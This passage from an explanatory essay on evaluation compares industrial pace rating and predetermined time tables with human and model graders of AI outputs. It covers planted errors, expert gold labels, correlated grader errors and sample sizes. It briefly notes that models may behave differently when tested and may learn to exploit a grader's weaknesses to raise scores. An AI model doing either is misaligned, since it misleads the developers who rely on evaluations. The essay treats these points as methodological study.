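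| Version | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Several major errors lowered an answer's Elo rating by 270 points with the experts but only 66 with the crowd workers. Under the Elo formula, these gaps mean that experts would prefer the correct answer to the one with major errors about 83% of the time, and crowd workers about 59%. The crowd workers rated the long answer with major errors above the short correct one, while the experts did the reverse.

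The crowd workers look like flat observers, but these results can't prove it, because people who picked at random half the time would also pull the ratings together. A choice between two answers doesn't show whether a preference was small or careless. The experts judged only 200 pairs, against 5,280 for the whole experiment, so their ratings are also less precise. Wu and Aji then asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. A separate question about accuracy helps only if the grader checks the facts. Asking separately made GPT-4 a better judge of accuracy, but it didn't significantly improve the crowd workers' judgements.

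### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

A grader may do well on planted errors and badly on the errors that models actually make. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested an automated system that decides whether to withhold answers drawn from a database. Its rule-based checks caught every planted error of the kinds they covered. For the kinds covered by its model-based checks, the system withheld 70 to 90% of the answers with planted errors. But it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself. The figures for planted errors were inflated, because the system had already withheld at least a third of the answers before errors were planted in them.

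In OpenAI's project, by contrast, planted bugs were harder to catch and more severe than natural ones. But the contractors had tried to make their bugs subtle, and the natural bugs included only those an earlier grader had caught. Neither set represented the errors that graders routinely miss. Planted errors can therefore make graders look better or worse than they are, depending on who plants them and how.

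A developer could avoid some of this by starting with an answer in which a model made a real mistake, rather than damaging a good answer. An expert could correct only that mistake and use the two versions as the test pair, though somebody still has to find the mistake first. Mistakes revealed by users' complaints or failed software would be especially useful, because they include some that graders missed.

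### Errors beyond a grader's knowledge

A model may behave differently when somebody is testing it, and adjusting graders' scores can't correct for behaviour they never see. Graders can also lack the knowledge or time to recognise an error in outputs they do see.

Popov and colleagues compared three groups of people who marked errors in translations.

| Group | Median time per translated passage | Errors marked per passage |
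|---|---|---|
| Annotators for a standard translation contest | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators with advanced English | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional linguists | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The first two groups used nearly the same method, so the method can't explain why one marked five times as many errors. The groups differed in both expertise and time, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. More marks don't necessarily mean better grading, since some of the extra errors may be matters of taste. Planting a few agreed errors in the passages would have shown how many real ones each group missed.

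Training seems to help only a little with this problem. Medical journals have studied it with peer reviewers, who also look for faults in other people's work. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, used a trial that randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to two kinds of training or to none, and examined which errors they found. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

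Practice with a scoring scale is even less likely to help, because it teaches graders how many points to take off for an error they have already noticed. To find out which kind of help a grader needs, a developer can point out a planted error the grader missed and ask for a new score. If the score falls as far as the panel's, the grader already knows how to use the scale and needs more time, a source to check facts against, or work in a subject they know better.

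## What happens when a table or a machine replaces the rater?

Engineers who distrusted observers' judgement tried to replace it with tables of how long each motion should take. Similarly, AI developers ask experts to grade a few hundred outputs, tune a model to reproduce those grades, and let the model score everything else. Either way, one source of scores replaces many, so most of the disagreement between raters disappears. But the table is still based on work that somebody rated, and the model on grades that somebody chose, so any errors in those judgements carry over to every later score.

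### Synthetic rating

In synthetic rating, an observer times the whole job but works out the worker's pace from a table. The table needs to cover only one or two of the job's motions:

rating = tabulated time ÷ observed time

If picking up a part should take 0.12 minutes at normal pace and the worker takes 0.10, the rating is 0.12 ÷ 0.10 = 120%. The observer then applies 120% to the rest of the job. Robert Morrow proposed the method in a 1946 textbook, and Ahmad and colleagues still count it among the four main ways of rating.

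The method assumes that a worker who is 20% faster than normal on one motion is 20% faster on all of them. Workers who know which motions are in the table can exploit this. Suppose the rest of the job should take 0.40 minutes at normal pace. A worker does the tabulated motion in 0.10 minutes, which earns a rating of 1.20, then dawdles through the rest in 0.45 minutes. The observer calculates a normal time of 0.45 × 1.20 = 0.54 minutes for that part, which is 35% too long.

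Honest workers may not speed up evenly either. Ritzema tested a version of synthetic rating that replaces the table with the observer's own ratings of the easy elements, so it also assumes that workers speed up evenly. For each person on each job, Ritzema made one comparison for the three slower effort levels and one for the three faster ones, eight in all. None was significant. The highest test statistic was 2.06, and the threshold for significance was 5.32.

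Ritzema's own timings suggest the test was too weak to detect a difference. The table gives one woman's average times, in minutes, for assembling a clevis, a U-shaped metal fastener.

| Effort level | Unskilled elements | Skilled elements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 0.150 | 0.174 |
| 3 | 0.120 | 0.142 |
| 4 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| 6 (fastest) | 0.105 | 0.136 |

Between levels 1 and 3, both times fell by about a fifth. Between levels 4 and 6, the unskilled time fell by 15% and the skilled time by less than 1%, yet the statistic for this comparison was only 0.135. It was so low because Ritzema's calculation treated the two unskilled elements as repeated measurements of the same thing. At level 4, one took 0.037 minutes and the other 0.087. The calculation counted this ordinary difference in length as random error, which obscured the change in pace.

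If the pattern is real, it can cause large errors. An observer who took level 4 as normal would give the unskilled elements a rating of 118% at level 6. Applying that rating to the skilled elements gives them a normal time of 0.160 minutes instead of 0.137, which is 17% too long. Five cycles from one person can't establish the pattern, but Ritzema's eight non-significant results are little evidence against it.

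### Building the whole standard from tables

Predetermined time systems use neither a stopwatch nor a rating. The best known, Methods-Time Measurement (MTM), dates from the 1940s. An analyst breaks a job into basic motions such as reach, grasp, move, position and release, looks up a time for each, and adds the times. Workers gain nothing by slowing down for a study, because nobody times them.

Martin favoured a rival system called Work-Factor. Its times depend on which part of the body moves, how far it moves, how much control the motion needs, and how much weight or resistance it meets. An analyst can check the distance with a ruler and the weight with a scale.

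The analyst still makes some judgements, such as how much control a motion needs, so two analysts can get different times for the same job. Adding up the motion times also assumes that each motion takes the same time whatever comes before and after it. MTM has special rules for motions that people make at the same time, but no table can cover every combination.

### Whose normal pace is in the table?

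H. B. Maynard, G. J. Stegemerten and J. L. Schwab built MTM's original tables from films of workers at the Westinghouse Brake and Signal Corporation. Three engineers rated each performance during filming, using the Westinghouse system. If the three ratings weren't close together, the founders discarded the film. They then counted frames to time each motion, and adjusted that time by the rating.

Suppose a reach lasted eight frames at 16 frames a second, or half a second, and the engineers rated the worker at 110%. The reach then goes into the table as 0.55 seconds. If the correct rating was 100%, that time is 10% too long, both in the table and in every later standard that uses it, even for factories the engineers never visited.

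MTM therefore moved pace rating to the stage when the tables were made, and a few engineers did it once for everyone who would use them. Maynard and Stegemerten had also helped devise the rating system the engineers used, so both the scale and the tables reflected the same people's idea of normal pace. Discarding films on which the engineers disagreed reduced scatter but couldn't remove a bias all three shared.

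Researchers at Cornell University checked the tables independently in 1949, using cameras that ran at 64 frames a second. At that speed, an error of one frame in a half-second reach is about 3%, compared with 12.5% at 16 frames a second. They got very similar times, although filming can't establish what pace is normal. They also found some small discrepancies, which later versions of the tables corrected.

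Comparing MTM with time study doesn't settle this either. Moores compared the two on six operations in 1968, and MTM's founders had made similar comparisons. The two methods may give the same time only because the observer and the founders learned the same normal pace, and if the times differ, somebody still has to decide which is right.

### Turning experts' judgement into a model grader

Developers who want a model grader to apply experts' standards usually start with gold labels, which are grades they treat as correct. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, does this for answers about the news.

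Forum AI first interviews senior experts about particular AI answers, asking what they noticed and what would have changed their minds. A small group turns the interviews into written standards, which other experts apply separately to a set of answers. If agreement among these experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, is below 0.67, the group revises the wording. A senior expert settles individual disagreements, and the results become the gold labels.

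The company then fixes the standards and adjusts the model grader until it reproduces the labels about as well as it can. Somebody reviews the grader's working after each change. Ordinary code does any step that needs no judgement, such as adding up a score. Finally, the company tests the grader on labels it didn't use for tuning.

Goldfarb and colleagues report results for four judgements: what type of source an answer cites (such as scholarly or commercial), whether a government controls the outlet, whether the answer is politically neutral, and, if not, which way it leans.

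| Judgement | Labels for tuning | Labels for testing | Alpha between two experts | Grader matched gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source (six types) | about 230 | 146 | 0.83 | 79% |
| State-controlled outlet | about 230 | 147 | 0.69 | 97% |
| Politically neutral | about 100 | 159 | 0.72 | 86% |
| Political lean | about 60 | 99 | 0.65 | 78% |

The 97% accuracy is partly due to how rare state-controlled outlets were, since a grader that never flagged any would also have scored well. Goldfarb and colleagues also report 92% accuracy when flagged and unflagged outlets are weighted equally as groups. If the grader wrongly flagged almost no outlets, it must have missed about one in six of the state-controlled ones.

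The neutrality results allow a rough comparison between the grader and an expert. About 62% of the test answers failed the neutrality standard, so an alpha of 0.72 means the two experts disagreed on about 13% of answers. The senior expert had to side with one of them each time, so on average each expert differed from the gold label on about 7% of answers. The grader differed on 14%. This comparison favours the experts, because their own verdicts supplied the labels. Having another expert grade the same answers would be fairer.

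### Could a capable model do without the experts?

Goldfarb and colleagues also had two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, invent their own systems for scoring sources. The agents got a short task description and some examples, but no expert labels, and could revise their work once. The researchers compared the two agents with a version of Claude Code that had the experts' guidance.

| Agreement with experts | Claude with guidance | Claude alone | Codex alone |
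|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Ranking whole answers by their sources (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in an answer's score, out of 100 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The experts' guidance clearly made a large difference, but Goldfarb and colleagues didn't test their conclusion that better prompts can't replace it. The experts counted a source as bad if it was commercial, informal, state-controlled or outside its field of competence. The unguided agents had to guess this definition, so their low scores don't show that they would have misapplied it if they had been given it. Testing an agent with the written standards but no labels would show how much of the improvement came from the tuning and how much from telling the model what the experts wanted.

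Even with guidance, the correlation for whole answers was only 0.37. Averaging the scores of an answer's sources probably gives most answers similar scores, which makes them hard to rank. A grader can therefore classify individual sources well and still be poor at judging which of two answers has better sources.

### How the experts' choices carry over

The experts decided that the grader should flag RT and Xinhua as state-controlled, but not the BBC or Deutsche Welle, which are publicly funded and editorially independent. They also decided that a model stays neutral when it argues one side at the user's request, and fails if it refuses. These choices are reasonable, but another panel could make different ones. A grader tuned well to either panel's choices would reproduce them and score equally well on its test.

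Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus isn't objective truth, that an equally qualified panel might produce different labels, and that a single label hides real uncertainty. This would be a larger problem for work like GDPval's, where experts agreed only 71% of the time. If one expert settles all the disagreements, the grader can reproduce that person's taste.

This is the same problem MTM has. A table or a model grader also gives almost the same score every time, so running it twice will show excellent consistency, even if its scores are far too high or too low.

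### Do model graders make the same mistakes?

Experiments with older models show that a model can give stable scores and still have a blind spot. In *Can GPT replace human raters?* (Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues, 2025), three GPT models rated 687 English and Italian metaphors. Depending on the metaphor, they rated how familiar it was, how easy it was to picture, or how natural it seemed. The models got nearly the same instructions as the people in earlier studies.

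Each model rated the metaphors in two independent sessions, and its ratings hardly changed. The researchers had expected poor consistency because small changes in a prompt can change a model's answers, but they used the same prompts both times and the setting that makes a model's output most predictable. They also averaged each model's three most likely ratings, weighted by probability, which smooths out small changes.

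The models' ratings generally rose and fell with people's, but less closely for metaphors that draw heavily on the senses or bodily movement. Repeating the sessions wouldn't have revealed this weakness, because the models gave much the same ratings each time.

Mangiaterra and colleagues also tested the models' ratings without treating human ratings as the correct answers. They used the ratings to predict how quickly people responded to metaphors and how strongly their brains reacted, and the models' ratings worked about as well as people's. This is good evidence that the models had captured something real. Many of the human ratings were online before the models' training data ended, but the models did best on the English ratings of naturalness, which were not online by then, so they weren't just remembering published ratings. That set also included literal and nonsensical sentences, though,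 which probably made its ratings easier to match.

Using several different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared models' answers on multiple-choice tests. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they chose wrong answers at random on a four-option question, they would match a third of the time. Larger, more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that model graders favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own.

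These are strong reasons to expect panels of model graders to share errors. They don't show that model graders agree with each other more than with people, because a multiple-choice test has an answer key and most grading doesn't. Goldfarb and colleagues warn that two models may agree that an answer is balanced when an expert would say it isn't. A developer can measure this by having two people and two models grade the same outputs, then comparing agreement within each pair with agreement between people and models.

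Shared errors limit what a larger panel can achieve. If each grader's error is typically σ and the errors of any two graders have a correlation of r, the typical error of the average of k graders is

error of the average = σ × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ k)

Suppose each grader is typically off by 10 points. If their errors are unrelated, the average of five graders is typically off by 4.5 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by 7.7 points, and adding more such graders can't bring that below 7.1. Adding one person who makes different mistakes may help more than adding five models.

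### The case for a fixed standard

People who prefer tables can accept all this and still argue that one known bias is better than a hundred unknown ones. If a firm finds that its table allows 5% too much time, it can divide every standard by 1.05. If a hundred observers set the standards, each with a different level error, the firm has to work out who studied each job and how generous that person was. Similarly, a developer who finds a fault in a model grader can fix it and regrade every old output, but can't ask last year's contractors to redo their work.

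Martin also argued that predetermined times are "self policing". A stopwatch can't reliably time anything much shorter than 0.03 minutes, so an observer who records 0.03 minutes can't break that figure down. An analyst using a table adds up the same 0.03 minutes from several smaller motions. If the worker's parts bin later moves closer, anyone can find the line for that reach and change it. A union can also dispute one line of a table without accusing an observer of misjudging a worker.

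This is a strong argument for tables but a weaker one for model graders. People can inspect the written standards and any code that adds up the scores. But they can't look up the model's judgement as they would a value in a table, and a written explanation of a score may not describe how the model reached it. Forum AI also keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train their models to pass them. That is sensible, but it means outsiders have to trust the company's account of how well its grader works.

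A fixed standard also gives people longer to learn its weaknesses. Workers can't change the times in MTM's tables by working differently, but a developer who trains a model to score well with one grader may teach it to exploit that grader's weaknesses, which raises the scores without improving the answers.

Being easy to correct helps only if somebody looks for errors. MTM's basic data last changed in 1973, 25 years after publication. The tables may have been right by then, but the lack of changes since doesn't prove it.

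### What people still have to check

People have to supply the gold labels and keep supplying some that the developer doesn't use for tuning. Goldfarb and colleagues tested their main standards on about 150 labels each. For neutrality, where the grader matched 86% of 159 labels, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. Halving that margin would take about 640 labels. A developer who checks only 30 labels would have a margin of about 12 points, too wide to separate a good grader from a mediocre one.

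Testing whether a grader catches rare failures takes far more work. If 2% of answers contain a dangerous mistake, a random sample of 150 will include about three, and catching all three proves very little. A grader that catches 60 out of 60 could still be missing about 5% of such mistakes, and finding 60 by random sampling would take about 3,000 answers. Forum AI partly avoids this problem by adding extra examples from rare categories, and developers can also use planted errors and failures that users have reported. But they shouldn't check only the answers that the grader flagged, because that would leave out the mistakes it missed.

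Human labels can also correct a grader's overall pass rate. Suppose a grader passes 80% of 10,000 answers, and experts check a random 400 of them. The experts fail 48 that the grader passed and pass 16 that it failed. On net, the grader passed 32 too many of the 400, or 8 percentage points, so the best estimate of the true pass rate is 72%.

This estimate has a margin of about 4 points, barely narrower than the 4.4 points from the experts' 400 labels alone. The grader's other 9,600 scores add little because the grader and the experts disagree so often. If they had disagreed on only 20 of the 400, the margin would be about 2 points. A model grader therefore saves expert labour on this kind of estimate only when it agrees closely with the experts.

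A developer should repeat the check whenever the grader changes, which costs little because the old labels still work. But if new models write longer reports or make subtler mistakes, the developer can't use the old labels to test how well the grader handles them, and has to pay experts to label new answers.

None of these checks reveals an error in the experts' own standard. To look for one, a developer can have somebody else choose a second panel to label the same test answers. If the two panels differ on 15% of them, a grader that matches the first panel 86% of the time may match the second much less often, and improving its agreement with the first could reduce its agreement with the second.
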